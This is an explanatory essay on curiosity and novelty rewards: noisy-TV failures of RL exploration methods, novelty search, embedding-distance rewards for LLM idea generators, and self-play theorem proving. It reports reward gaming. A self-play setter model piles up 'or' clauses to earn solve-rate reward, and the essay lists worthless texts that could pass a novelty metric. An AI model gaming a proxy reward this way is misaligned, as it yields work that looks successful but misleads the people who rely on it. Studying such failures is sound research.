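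Two groups found that noise can impair random network distillation, which many researchers had assumed was immune to it. Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested the method in a small grid world where one otherwise useless action filled about half of the next observation with random numbers. The method explored well without this action and poorly with it. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2022) found that the method's performance also dropped badly in a maze where a layer of random pixels appeared whenever the agent chose to do nothing.

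The likely reason is the number of different images. A predictor can learn the answers for 30 of them, but even a grid of 10 by 10 black and white squares can show 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10³⁰. Each pattern has a fixed answer, but the agent will almost never see the same one twice, so every burst of static looks like a new place unless the predictor can generalise from the patterns it has seen.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues found a similar weakness in ensembles, which train several predictors and reward the agent where their forecasts disagree. In principle, the predictors should all learn the same average forecast for a random screen, leaving no disagreement to reward. The ensemble resisted the noise in the grid world. It failed in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, where an extra action replaced the next frame with random photographs, and in Mario it did considerably worse with random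 pixels than with photographs.

### Subtracting the noise

*Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of their paper, divides a predictor's expected squared error into three parts. Noise is the part that no predictor could remove. Bias is the gap between the truth and what the predictor would forecast on average over many possible training sets. Variance is the error that comes from training on one limited set. A curious agent should look for variance, but it can observe only the total error.

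Mavor-Parker and colleagues therefore trained a predictor with two outputs, a forecast μ and the variance σ² that it expects around the forecast. The agent earns the squared error minus the total expected variance, with a weight η:

r = ‖x′ − μ‖² − η Σσ²

In the invented building, the variance of the screen is also 0.97, so with η = 1 the two terms cancel and the screen gives no reward. The corridor contains no real noise and should keep giving its full reward until the predictor has learned it.

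In the grid world, the noise barely affected this agent, while a plain prediction-error agent visited far fewer places. In Mario and Space Invaders, it was the only one of the five methods compared that kept exploring well when the random photographs were available, but random network distillation and Pathak and colleagues' features both did better when there was no noise. Of five copies trained separately in Bank Heist, two explored well, two explored extremely well, and one stopped exploring.

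The method depends on a good estimate of the noise, and its training doesn't guarantee one. The predictor learns both outputs by minimising

‖x′ − μ‖²/σ² + λ log σ²

With λ = 1, this formula is lowest when the estimated variance equals the predictor's current average squared error, whatever the cause of that error. If the variance estimate adapts faster than the forecast, it will include error in the corridor that the predictor has not yet learned to remove, which cancels the reward there too. With λ = 0.1, the setting in the grid world, the formula is lowest when the variance is ten times the average squared error. Mavor-Parker and colleagues compensated for overestimates of the variance by setting negative rewards to zero.

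The agent's vulnerability to noise also depended on the settings. In an early version of the grid-world experiment with noise present, raising λ from 0.1 to 1 cut the number of new places the agent found from 92 to 5. In Mario, the setting that took the agent furthest without noise (1,092 units) gave the worst result of the five tested when noise was available (451 units), so a designer who tuned the method on the game without noise would have chosen that setting.

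The Mario and Space Invaders experiments use η = 2, so randomness lowers the reward instead of adding nothing to it. Suppose a third room in the invented building has the same random screen plus a pattern that adds 0.5 in learnable error. The agent's reward there would be 1.47 − 1.93, or about −0.47, so it would avoid the room and never learn the pattern.

### Reconstructing the outcome in hindsight

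Jarrett and colleagues avoid estimating the amount of noise. They use the example of a bet on a hidden die. Someone who bets on six and loses could not have predicted the loss, but can work out afterwards that the die showed a number from one to five. That fully explains the loss, and more bets would teach them nothing about the game. Someone who did not know the rules would still be puzzled after seeing the die.

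Their agent therefore earns reward for failing to reconstruct an outcome after the event. One network looks at what happened and writes a summary z of the unpredictable part. Another tries to reconstruct the outcome from the previous observation, the action and z. The reward is

r = (1/λ) × reconstruction error + dependence

where dependence measures how much z reveals about the earlier observation and the action. Without this term, z could simply be a copy of the outcome, which would make every reconstruction perfect and leave the agent nothing to explore.

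For the invented screen, z is a number from 1 to 30 that identifies the image shown, so the reconstruction is exact and the reward is zero. This also works with a remote control, because the number can be treated as drawn at every step but used only if the agent presses the button. The number is then independent of the agent's choice, even though the agent decides whether it has any effect. In the corridor, z cannot supply the missing knowledge without depending on where the agent is, so the reward lasts until the agent has learned the corridor.

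Jarrett and colleagues added this reward to an existing curiosity method called BYOL-Explore. In their maze, the original method got stuck on blocks that moved at random, and when doing nothing produced noise, it did nothing endlessly. The new version explored as well with the noise as without it. In Montezuma's Revenge with randomly repeated actions and no outside reward, the original explored almost nothing, while the new version found most of the rooms. The two did equally well when actions were not repeated, so adding the reward seems to do little harm when there is no such noise.

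These results mostly rest on three training runs per method, and a wider comparison on ten difficult games used only one. The method also needs extra networks to produce the summary and check its independence. Jarrett and colleagues proved that the reward vanishes once the agent has learned everything predictable, but the proof assumes that the networks can represent the world exactly and that training finds the best possible settings.

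### Rewarding progress

Schmidhuber's 1991 repair gives the simplest answer to the invented building. If e is the prediction error, learning progress is

r = e(before training) − e(after training)

The prediction error in the corridor falls by 0.27 over the first 100 visits, while the error on the screen hardly falls. If the predictor starts by forecasting all zeros, its error on the screen is 1, and learning the odds lowers this to 0.97. The agent can therefore never earn more than about 0.03 in total from the screen, compared with 4 from the corridor.

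Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, made this practical with a method called Learning Progress Monitoring. The obvious approach is to store the previous version of the predictor and run it on each new observation. They instead train a second network, the error model, to estimate how large an error the previous version would have made on average in the same situation. The reward is that estimate minus the current error, with both errors as logarithms:

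r = expected log error of previous version − log error of current version

Under certain assumptions, including normally distributed random errors, this reward is provably zero exactly when the predictor has gained no information. Comparing single errors instead of an average can give a negative reward even when the predictor has learned something.

The table shows the reward each method would give in the invented building if its estimates were perfect. Designers rescale rewards, so only the comparisons within a row matter.

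| Reward | Screen, once the agent knows the odds | Corridor at the start | Corridor at visit 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.97 | 4 | 0.125 |
| Error minus noise, η = 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.125 |
| Hindsight error, λ = 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.125 |
| Learning progress over 100 visits | 0 | 0.27 | 0.009 |
| Learning Progress Monitoring, updating every 100 visits | 0 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The last row follows from the logarithm. Halving an error always changes its logarithm by the same amount, so the agent earns as much for reducing an error from 0.002 to 0.001 as from 4 to 2. It could therefore keep refining predictions that are already almost perfect for as long as they continue to improve. Laboratories do something similar when they measure a known constant to one more decimal place. The extra precision is sometimes valuable, but the agent earns the same reward whether or not it is.

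Hou and colleagues tested the method in three versions of a maze with 2,176 places to visit: a clean one, one with a wall of static, and one in which doing nothing produced a random photograph. The agent visited about 1,348 places on average across the three, 95 more than with the next best method. The advantage came entirely from the noisy versions. In the clean maze, an agent rewarded for distance from earlier observations visited 1,276 places, while the reported averages imply about 1,269 for Hou and colleagues' agent. In Atari games, their method had the best score in four of six comparisons. When random photographs were available in Space Invaders, it lost 3.9% of its score, while the method that did best on the clean game lost all of its score.

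The method runs two networks. Hou and colleagues say this takes about as much computation as Mavor-Parker and colleagues' predictor and much less than an ensemble. The method gives no curiosity reward until it has collected enough past errors to train the error model.

A more basic limitation is that learning progress can't reward a problem before the learner starts to improve on it, which takes years for many good research problems. If the corridor's error stayed at 4 for the first 5,000 visits and then fell quickly, the agent would see no progress during those visits and could not distinguish the corridor from the screen.

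An agent can also run out of reward. Pathak and colleagues trained a prediction-error agent on the first level of Super Mario Bros. and moved it to the third, where it covered an average distance of 319 without further training. After more training on the third level with curiosity as the only reward, the average fell to 97. The agent could not get past a difficult point and everything before it was familiar, so it received almost no reward and its policy gradually got worse. AM's ratings dwindled in much the same way. A fix that correctly reduces the reward for noise to zero makes this more likely, because it removes another source of reward.

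### Ignoring noise is not enough

In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) worked out what an agent would do if it perfectly maximised various curiosity rewards. In their main example, a machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At the start, the agent must choose permanently between two modes. Inspection mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but turns off a display. Play mode keeps on the display, which responds to button presses with partly random digits and colours. The agent already knows the odds of each response, so it can learn nothing from the display.

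A perfect agent rewarded for surprise skips the inspection. So does one rewarded for rarely seen observations, if the run lasts at least 64 steps, and so does one rewarded for influence over what it will observe. The display responds to the agent's buttons, so it attracts the agent for the same reason the television with a remote control does.

Rewarding changes in the agent's beliefs avoids this mistake but can give the agent more reward for learning less. One reward that Viteri and colleagues examine adds up the absolute changes in the agent's probabilities. Suppose that 16 possibilities are equally likely and that four yes-or-no facts would settle which is true. One action reveals all four facts at once, and another reveals only three, one at a time. Learning all four at once raises one probability from 1/16 to 1 and lowers the other 15 to zero, a total change of 1.875. Learning a single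 fact rules out half of the remaining possibilities, a total change of 1, so learning three in succession gives a total reward of 3.

A reward in bits of information does not have this fault, since four facts are worth four bits however the agent learns them. Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that always rises when exploration strictly improves, but no general algorithm can compute it. Their examples are tiny artificial worlds, so they don't show how often trained agents make such mistakes. But better training would not help, because the agents in the proofs already maximise their rewards perfectly.

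### Does randomness attract people too?

Hou and colleagues took their idea from an experiment with people. *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) found that people keep track of how fast they are learning. Hou and colleagues interpret this to mean that people tend to observe whatever teaches them most, which should protect them from noise because noise teaches them nothing.

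Looking for progress instead of surprise would protect people from random noise only as well as they can estimate their own progress. Someone who guesses the results of coin tosses isn't learning, but over a short period they may appear to be. If they guess ten tosses and then ten more, they have a 25% chance of getting at least two more right in the second round than in the first. With 100 tosses in each round, the chance of improving by at least the same 20 percentage points is only about 0.3%. People who judge their progress from a few attempts could therefore stay with a random source for some time.

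It is also unclear how a brain would distinguish noise from what it has yet to learn. Yu and Dayan proposed that the brain chemical acetylcholine signals expected uncertainty. Building on this theory, Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest that it specifically signals uncertainty that no learning could remove, which would let an animal ignore a noisy screen much as their agent does. They proposed a virtual-reality experiment with mice to test this, but when they wrote, it was still unknown whether acetylcholine signals that kind of uncertainty or the kind that learning can reduce.

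### Noise in the laboratory

An automated laboratory can also control how much noise it observes, because it chooses its own instruments and sample sizes. Suppose its reward is the squared difference between each study's result and its prediction. Its predictions are already correct, and it can take 10,000 measurements, each with a random error of variance 1. If it runs 100 studies of 100 measurements, the average reward is 0.01 per study and the total is about 1. If it runs 2,500 studies of four measurements, the average is 0.25 and the total is about 625. The smaller studies earn about 625 times as much reward, although the laboratory discovers nothing in either case.

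This fault is easy to correct, because statisticians know how random error shrinks with sample size. The designer can subtract 0.25 from the reward for each small study and 0.01 from the reward for each large one, and both programmes then earn about zero. Errors from a drifting sensor or a contaminated sample are harder to correct, because the laboratory would have to estimate them from its own data. As with Mavor-Parker and colleagues' predictor, it could mistake its own ignorance for noise.

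Subtracting the average also leaves extreme results that arise by chance. Among 2,500 studies with no real effect to find, the most surprising result will almost certainly lie more than three standard errors from the prediction. A laboratory that follows up this anomaly will probably see it disappear. In units of the squared standard error, the surprise falls from more than 9 to about 1. A crude measure of learning progress would count this fall as a success, although the laboratory's model has not changed. It is safer to compare the old and new versions of the model on the same measurements, which neither version has trained on.

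Such precautions could also make a laboratory ignore something important. In 1964 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, radio astronomers at Bell Labs, could not get rid of a faint hiss in their antenna, which turned out to be radiation left over from the early universe. A predictor could have learned the average level of the hiss fairly quickly, leaving only random fluctuations. Learning progress, noise subtraction and hindsight would then all have cut the reward to about zero before anyone knew where the hiss came from. The discovery came from explaining the hiss, but a reward for better predictions gives a system no reason to look for an explanation once its predictions are good.

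## Rewarding distance from earlier work

The curiosity rewards in the previous section all need a network that makes predictions. A system can also seek novelty by recording what earlier attempts did and scoring each new attempt by its distance from them. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) showed that a search guided only by this score can solve a maze that a search for the goal itself fails to solve. When they removed two of the maze's walls, the novelty search failed in 95 of 100 runs.

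### Novelty search

Novelty search changes one step of an evolutionary algorithm. Such an algorithm keeps a population of candidates, in this case small neural networks that each steer a robot, and breeds the next generation from the best ones, usually those closest to some goal. Novelty search instead breeds from the most unusual candidates and gives no reward for approaching the goal.

The experimenter first decides how to describe a robot's behaviour in numbers, for example by the coordinates of the place where it stopped. The novelty score of a behaviour x is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours, μ₁ to μₖ:

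ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

The neighbours come from the current population and an archive. Any behaviour that scores above a threshold enters the archive permanently, which makes the search less likely to return to behaviours it has already found.

Suppose k is 3 and, as in Lehman and Stanley's mazes, "distance" means the square of the straight-line distance. The goal is at (12, 0), behind a wall. Three earlier robots stopped in the dead end in front of it, at (9, 0), (10, 0) and (10, 1). Robot A stops at (11, 0), one unit from the goal. Its squared distances from the earlier three are 4, 1 and 2, so it scores about 2.3. Robot B stops at (0, 5), which is 13 units from the goal, and scores about 116.

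An algorithm that rewards closeness to the goal breeds from A, and its robots keep pushing against the wall. Novelty search breeds from B, which may have found the start of a way around the wall. B's advantage doesn't last, because a position scores lower once other robots have stopped near it. If three robots had already stopped one unit away from B's position, B would have scored only 1.

The obvious reward for learning to walk, distance travelled, can also mislead. The best beginner may be the robot that falls furthest forward, and the algorithm then refines the fall. Novelty search rewards new ways of falling until they run out, after which a robot has to stay upright to do anything new. In 50 simulated runs, robots from novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for robots selected for distance.

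### The maze with two walls missing

In the maze experiments, each robot had sensors for nearby walls and for the direction of the goal. Novelty search compared robots only by where they stopped. Both original mazes had dead ends close to the goal, and in the hard one a robot had to go well away from the goal before it could reach it. Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search against selection for closeness to the goal and, in the two closed mazes, against random selection.

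| Maze | Novelty search: runs solved | Closeness to goal: runs solved | Random selection: runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

Even in the medium maze, novelty search needed only about a third as many trials as selection for closeness to the goal. The hard maze result shows that a sensible-looking measure of progress can be no more useful than chance. It doesn't show that novelty is the better guide in general, because the maze was designed to mislead a robot that heads for the goal, and Lehman and Stanley warn against drawing that conclusion.

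Removing the two walls let robots leave the maze for a large empty area. Inside the maze, a robot usually had to get better at avoiding walls before it could stop somewhere new, but outside it only had to set off in a slightly different direction. Two robots that each travel 300 units in a straight line, on headings one degree apart, finish about five units from each other without learning anything about the maze.

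The empty ground distracts the search much as the television distracted the curious agents, but without any randomness. Each stopping place really is new, so filtering out noise would not help. Selecting for closeness to the goal did no better in the open maze, so returning to the ordinary reward would not have solved the problem.

### Someone has to choose the space

Novelty search does not reward progress toward a goal, but experimenters still use their knowledge of the task when they choose which behaviour to record. Lehman and Stanley recorded where each robot stopped because the task was to reach a particular place in the maze. A robot that keeps finding new places to stop in a closed maze will eventually stop at the goal. If they had instead recorded how many times a robot turned round, it could have earned novelty rewards indefinitely by spinning in its starting corner.

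They tried several other descriptions in the closed hard maze. In one, they recorded a robot's position 200 times during its run, giving 400 numbers instead of two, and the search still solved the maze consistently without a significant loss of speed. A very coarse description, which divided stopping places into only 16 squares, also worked, though the search took about three times as long. Describing each robot only by its distance from the goal did serious harm, since this treats robots in quite different corridors as identical if they are equally far away. The search then solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs.

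So a long description is not necessarily a problem. Lehman and Stanley attribute this to their algorithm, which starts with tiny networks and gradually adds connections, so it finds simple behaviours before erratic ones, and to the walls, which limit what a robot can do. Neither protection carries over well to research ideas, because a language model can write almost any text from the start and few physical limits restrict how one proposal can differ from another.

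Lehman and Stanley also checked whether each robot had reached the goal, and stopped the search when one had. Without that check, the search would have continued past the solution, producing robots that ended up in slightly different parts of the maze. They admit that a human observer would find such results underwhelming. A laboratory searching for valuable ideas can't immediately check whether it has found one.

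### Minimum standards and local contests

One way to address the problem of the open maze is to require a candidate to meet a minimal criterion before its novelty counts. Lehman and Stanley compare this to natural evolution, where an organism can live in almost any way as long as it reproduces. In the open maze, a criterion could disqualify any robot that finishes outside the original outline, which would have much the same effect as restoring the walls. In their tests in two mazes, novelty search with a minimal criterion found solutions more consistently than plain novelty search or selection for closeness to the goal.

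With the criterion, someone must once again use knowledge of the task to judge which differences are worth having. If the criterion is so demanding that no candidate in the first generation passes, the search has nothing to build on, like a reinforcement learning agent that never receives a reward. A lenient criterion avoids this problem but leaves more room for trivial differences.

Brant and Stanley (2017), in *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, took the approach further by evolving mazes along with the agents that had to solve them. A single run produced a broad range of mazes and successful routes. The designers still chose the criterion, having decided in advance that they wanted mazes and ways through them.

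Other methods reward quality and diversity together. *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (2024) describes MAP-Elites as the most popular of them. The user picks a few features and divides each into ranges, which creates a grid of cells. Each cell keeps only the best candidate found so far whose features fall within its ranges. With two features and 20 ranges for each, the grid holds at most 400 candidates. Near-identical candidates in the same cell compete for one place, so a trivial variation gains nothing unless it performs better.

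This limits how many differences can earn a place, but the user must now supply a measure of quality as well as the features. *DEI* (2026) applies MAP-Elites to programs called warriors, which fight one another in a simulated computer memory. One feature is the program's length multiplied by how long it survives, and the other is the share of the memory it touches. To measure the quality of the resulting programs, the researchers pit them against a fixed set of human-written warriors that were kept out of the search. A field without such a fair contest would need another outside test.

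*Quality Diversity* (2016) explains why a search often has to rely mostly on its measure of quality to find solutions that perform well. In a maze, seeking new stopping places also leads to the goal, but in most published applications, the kind of variety that interests people isn't tied to performance in this way. An engineer may want walking machines with two, four and six legs, but adding legs doesn't by itself make a machine walk well. The same is probably true of research ideas, since an unusual combination of topics can be worth pursuing or pointless.

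### Distance between texts

To apply the idea to language models, designers need a measure of distance between texts, and they usually get it from embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two such lists, treated as vectors. It is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are perpendicular.

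Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, used this distance to train small language models on mathematics problems, with correctness as the minimal criterion. For a correct answer,

novelty reward = 1 − highest similarity to any earlier answer to the same problem

and for a wrong answer the reward is zero. A correct solution with a similarity of 0.9 to its nearest predecessor earns 0.1. A wildly original wrong answer earns nothing.

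Adding this reward to a standard training method raised one model's average accuracy on six sets of problems by 4.0 percentage points, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts by 4.2 points. These gains are fairly good evidence that the reward did more than teach the model to reword its solutions, since rewording doesn't solve more problems. When every attempt at a problem was wrong, however, the novelty reward gave the model nothing to learn from, and Hu and colleagues needed a separate technique that restarted from promising partial solutions.

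The arrangement works only when there is an answer to check against. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) reports that training methods aimed at originality often do well in storytelling but struggle in science, where an idea also has to be sound. According to the paper, novelty without value produces arbitrary or incoherent ideas.

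### An idea generator with a distance reward

*Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, includes an experiment that trains an idea generator without any test of soundness. The generator is Qwen3-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters. It writes eight proposals for each research question. The system searches online for related work and scores every proposal by comparing it with four retrieved papers:

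total reward = format reward + novelty reward

The format reward is 1 if the model puts its reasoning and its final proposal in the prescribed sections, and 0 otherwise. For the novelty reward, the system first averages the cosine similarities between the proposal and the four papers:

S = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄) / 4

It then converts this average into an innovation score between 0 and 10:

innovation score = 10 × (1 − S)

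The novelty reward is 1 if the innovation score is above 5, and 0 otherwise. A score above 5 means the proposal's average similarity to the four papers is below 0.5. A well-formatted proposal that meets this threshold earns the maximum reward of 2.

Unlike novelty search, the thresholded reward gives the model no incentive to keep moving away from the literature once it is safely below 0.5, because an average similarity of 0.49 earns the same reward as one of 0.01. The training method also learns only from differences in reward within each group of eight proposals, so it favours none of them if all eight earn the same reward.

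Averaging is a weaker safeguard against near-duplicates than comparing a proposal with its nearest neighbour. Suppose the four similarities are 0.95, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.30. Their average is 0.475 and the innovation score is 5.25, so the proposal gets the full reward even though it nearly duplicates one of the papers. Hu and colleagues' formula would give it only 0.05. Papers retrieved for the same question tend to resemble each other, so such cases should be uncommon, but the reward does not rule them out.

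The model learned the format within a few training steps, and the novelty reward then rose more gradually. On the laboratory's own benchmark, the model's average novelty score increased from 49.36 to 62.06 out of 100. A much larger model from the same family, with 235 billion parameters, scored 62.05 without this training.

However, the benchmark's novelty score partly overlaps with the reward, because half of it measures dissimilarity to earlier work. The other half is how often language-model judges considered the proposal more novel than an expert's idea, with three judges voting twice each. A 25.4-point rise in either half alone would have produced the whole improvement, so the published average does not show how much each half contributed.

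The method also trains on the test questions, though without reference answers, so the gain is weak evidence of how the model would do on new questions. The training results cover only novelty, so they don't show whether feasibility and effectiveness fell from Qwen3-8B's pre-training-experiment scores of 20.58 and 26.12.

Even a fall in feasibility would be hard to interpret, because the benchmark measures feasibility partly by how closely a proposal's steps match a plan written by experts. A sound but unconventional method could therefore score lower. The Shanghai researchers warn that training for novelty alone risks producing implausible ideas, and they recommend adding rewards for rigour or feasibility.

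They illustrate the improvement with two proposals for predicting the three-dimensional structure of RNA. The model's proposal before training combined predictions of which parts of the molecule touch with energy functions from Rosetta, an established program. Its proposal after training combined a "dual-branch transformer", a "differentiable physics engine" and a "confidence-aware uncertainty module". The researchers consider the second proposal more specific and less generic, and it does name more parts. But these are all familiar kinds of machine-learning components, and one pair of examples can't show whether the second method is better or just described in more technical terms.

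### What would pass without a new idea

The reward has no term for whether a proposal answers the question, makes sense or could work, so several kinds of worthless text could earn it. The published account of the training mentions no such text, but it gives only averages and the RNA example, so the omission is weak evidence that none appeared.

| Text that could earn the novelty reward | Observed or only possible? |
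|---|---|
| A proposal about a different subject | Possible |
| Fluent nonsense in unusual vocabulary | Possible |
| A copy of a paper that the search did not retrieve | Possible |
| A known method described in unfamiliar technical terms | Possible; the RNA example does not rule it out |
| A patchwork of claims already published in separate papers | Novelty metrics missed this in tests; nobody has reported it from this training |

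Evidence for the last row comes from *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (Liu and Zhai, 2026). They scored a paper against a pool of earlier work, changed the pool, and checked whether the score moved in the right direction. When they added an exact copy or a paraphrase of the paper to the pool, two embedding-based metrics lowered the paper's novelty score almost every time. This suggests that paraphrasing a retrieved paper would be a poor way to game a distance reward.

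The same metrics did much worse when Liu and Zhai reworded a quarter of the paper's claims and planted each in a different earlier paper. One metric lowered the novelty score for 66% of papers and the other for 53%, when guessing would give about 50%. No single paper in the pool looked much like the one under test, although part of its content was no longer new. A model rewarded for distance from each retrieved paper could exploit this weakness by taking a little from many of them.

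Distance also depends on wording. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) cautions that an embedding cannot fully separate an idea from the language that expresses it. Some of the measured distance between two abstracts may reflect differences in style.

Comparisons with human judgement are also discouraging. *Navigating Ideation Space* (2026) tested three embedding models against experts' novelty scores. The best had a correlation of 0.333, which accounts for about 11% of the variation in the experts' scores, and the worst had 0.157. In *Beyond Pairwise Distance* (2026), embedding distance matched expert assessments least well of the distance measures compared. *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers* (2026) found no significant relation between semantic distance alone and peers' "New Finding" tags, although a score combining several kinds of distance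 agreed better with such tags.

Part of the mismatch may come from the human scores. Liu and Zhai studied machine-learning conference submissions that reviewers agreed were very high or very low in novelty. These ratings matched the accept or reject decision in at least 93% of cases, so reviewers may have been rating overall quality rather than novelty. A distance measure could therefore track novelty better than these correlations imply. It would still be a poor guide to which ideas are worth pursuing. Experts comparing research questions have preferred ones that were closer to the background papers than the generated questions were.

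The correlations would probably also be weaker for a generator trained on a distance reward, because these studies measured texts that nobody had optimised for distance.

Newer idea generators add the equivalent of minimal criteria. *TIGER* (2026) trains its model on a score for how well an idea fits a particular researcher's taste, and rewrites the idea in neutral language before scoring it so that persuasive wording doesn't raise the score. A separate language-model judge penalises ideas that repackage existing work, invent gaps in the literature, or would have little value even if they succeeded. Most of the worthless texts in the table should incur at least one of these penalties, but only if the judge recognises their faults.

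## Problem-setting models that turn to needless complexity

In self-play systems, one model earns credit for setting problems that another model can only just solve. This reward comes closer to measuring whether anyone could make progress on an idea, which a distance reward ignores. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, ran such a system for about 200 rounds. Without a check on quality, more than 80% of the problems came to have "either-or" conclusions, and solving them did little to help with the theorems the researchers cared about.

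### Problems at the edge of ability

In asymmetric self-play, one model (the setter) writes problems and another (the solver) attempts them. The solver learns from its correct solutions, while the setter learns to write problems that suit the solver's current ability.

The method addresses the same shortage of reward that curiosity was meant to relieve. In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) trained models to prove theorems in formal languages such as Lean, where a computer can check every step of a proof. With ordinary training, the solver eventually ran out of theorems it could learn from. At one stage, only 131 of its 2.5 million attempts at unproved theorems were correct. When a setter supplied conjectures matched to the solver's ability, the solver proved at least 47% of them.

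Researchers choose problems in a similar way. A doctoral student learns little from an exercise they can solve immediately, and may have nothing to show for three years spent on a problem that everyone else has failed to solve. A good supervisor suggests a problem of intermediate difficulty and also considers whether anyone would want the answer, which the usual self-play reward leaves out.

### A reward for being hard but solvable

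Bailey and colleagues let the solver make eight attempts at each problem. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the setter's basic reward is

solve-rate reward = 1 − s

but the reward is zero if every attempt fails or if the problem is among the easiest 30% in its batch.

| Successful attempts | s | Solve-rate reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 1/8 | 7/8 |
| 4 of 8 | 1/2 | 1/2, unless among the easiest 30% |
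| 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 |

Without the rule for total failure, the setter could earn the maximum by writing false statements, which nobody can prove.

Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of difficulty. If the solver's true chance of success is p, the average reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸, leaving aside the rule about the easiest 30%. With a true chance of 1/8, the solver fails all eight times in about a third of cases, so the average reward is 0.53 rather than 7/8. The average peaks at about 0.65, for problems the solver gets right roughly a quarter of the time.

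The setter's reward also depends on how much the solver's attempts vary. In one experiment, Bailey and colleagues used a training method that made the solver nearly deterministic, so it tended to solve a problem in all eight attempts or in none. Both results give the setter no reward, and the setter stopped learning.

The problem-setting model's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds, not on what the problem is about. A lemma that makes it possible to prove an important theorem earns the same reward as a pointless puzzle if the solver succeeds equally often on both.

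### Two hundred rounds of theorem proving

Bailey and colleagues wanted to solve as many of 3,323 target problems as possible, ranging from school to undergraduate mathematics. Software had translated the problems into Lean, and the researchers had removed any that looked false or that existing provers solved easily. The setter and solver both started as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a theorem-proving model with seven billion parameters. In each round, the solver made eight attempts at every target. For each target still unsolved, the setter wrote a related statement that was meant to be simpler and to help prove the target.

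When solve rate was the setter's only reward, its drift toward needless complexity became obvious after about four million generated outputs. The setter began to produce many more problems that the solver could solve, but their conclusions often joined several clauses with "or", a form found in fewer than 10% of the targets. The conclusions also grew, on average, to nearly ten times the length of those in the targets.

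Bailey and colleagues print two problems from round 195, both written for the same unsolved theorem about side lengths. The setter trained with a quality check wrote a related problem that assumed a particular order of size for the sides. This is a sensible intermediate step because a proof by cases of the original theorem has to deal with such orderings. The setter trained without the check produced a convoluted string of alternatives.

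A setter with this reward can exploit the word "or", because proving "A or B" requires proving only one of them. If A is the unsolved target, the setter can attach a provable B and get a statement that resembles the target but lets the solver avoid the hard part. Extra clauses can then make the statement difficult again. Suppose, as an invented example, that a conclusion has eight long clauses joined by "or" and only one is provable. A solver that picks a clause at random, and can prove the right one whenever it picks it, will succeed in one attempt out of eight on average. The setter's reward is then 7/8, although all the difficulty lies in finding the right clause.

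Proof checking didn't help because Lean checks only that a proof establishes its statement, and every accepted proof did. A stricter checker would have accepted the same problems. The solve rates were also accurate, and the setter had not tampered with any records. As with the agent watching static, the reward was high for something of little use.

### The Guide

The repair was a third copy of the model, which Bailey and colleagues call the Guide. They gave it a short round of training to get its answers into the right format and then froze it. The Guide compares each generated problem with its target and gives three marks: 0 to 5 for relevance, 0 or 1 for redundant assumptions, and 0 to 4 for the complexity of the conclusion. A complexity mark of 3 or 4 makes the whole score zero. Otherwise,

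Guide score = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

with a maximum of 8. The setter's reward is the solve-rate reward multiplied by this score, which the training software then rescales within each batch. The following invented problems show the effect, assuming that none of them is among the easiest 30%.

| Generated problem | Relevance / complexity / redundancy | Guide score | Solved | Reward before rescaling |
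|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful, clean lemma | 4 / 0 / 0 | 7 | 1 of 8 | 6.1 |
| Equally relevant but tangled | 4 / 3 / 0 | 0 | 1 of 8 | 0 |
| Clean lemma unrelated to the target | 1 / 0 / 0 | 4 | 1 of 8 | 3.5 |
| Ideal lemma, easier to prove | 5 / 0 / 0 | 8 | 5 of 8 | 3.0 |

The tangled problem gets no reward, as intended. But the formula weights tidiness so heavily that a clean, hard and irrelevant lemma scores higher than an ideal one that the solver proves five times out of eight.

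With the Guide in place, conclusions stayed about as short as those of the targets, and "or" stayed about as rare. This is less impressive because Bailey and colleagues had instructed the Guide to mark down long chains of alternatives. They arrived at those instructions through a long trial run, repeatedly reading the generated problems, looking for flaws and telling the Guide to penalise them. Lenat weeded out Eurisko's heuristics in much the same way, but he continued throughout the work.

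The number of targets solved is a better test, because nobody could write that into the Guide's instructions. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of targets solved so far and used it to estimate the share each version would eventually solve.

| Version | Estimated final share solved, or rank |
|---|---|
| Setter that sees the target, with Guide | 67.1% |
| The same without the Guide | 65.5% |
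| Setter that sees the target but does not train | Below both of these, above no setter |
| Setter that sees no target and has no Guide | No better than no setter |
| No setter, solver trained on targets only | About 60% |

The full method's lead of about seven points over training on the targets alone would amount to roughly 230 more theorems. The Guide accounts for only 1.6 points of that lead, or about 53 theorems. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the main curve to random halves of its data, the estimate had a standard deviation of 1.1 points. If the estimate without the Guide is equally uncertain, the 1.6-point gap is about as large as its standard error. The version with the Guide led throughout the actual training, though only by a small margin, and this is better evidence than the extrapolation.

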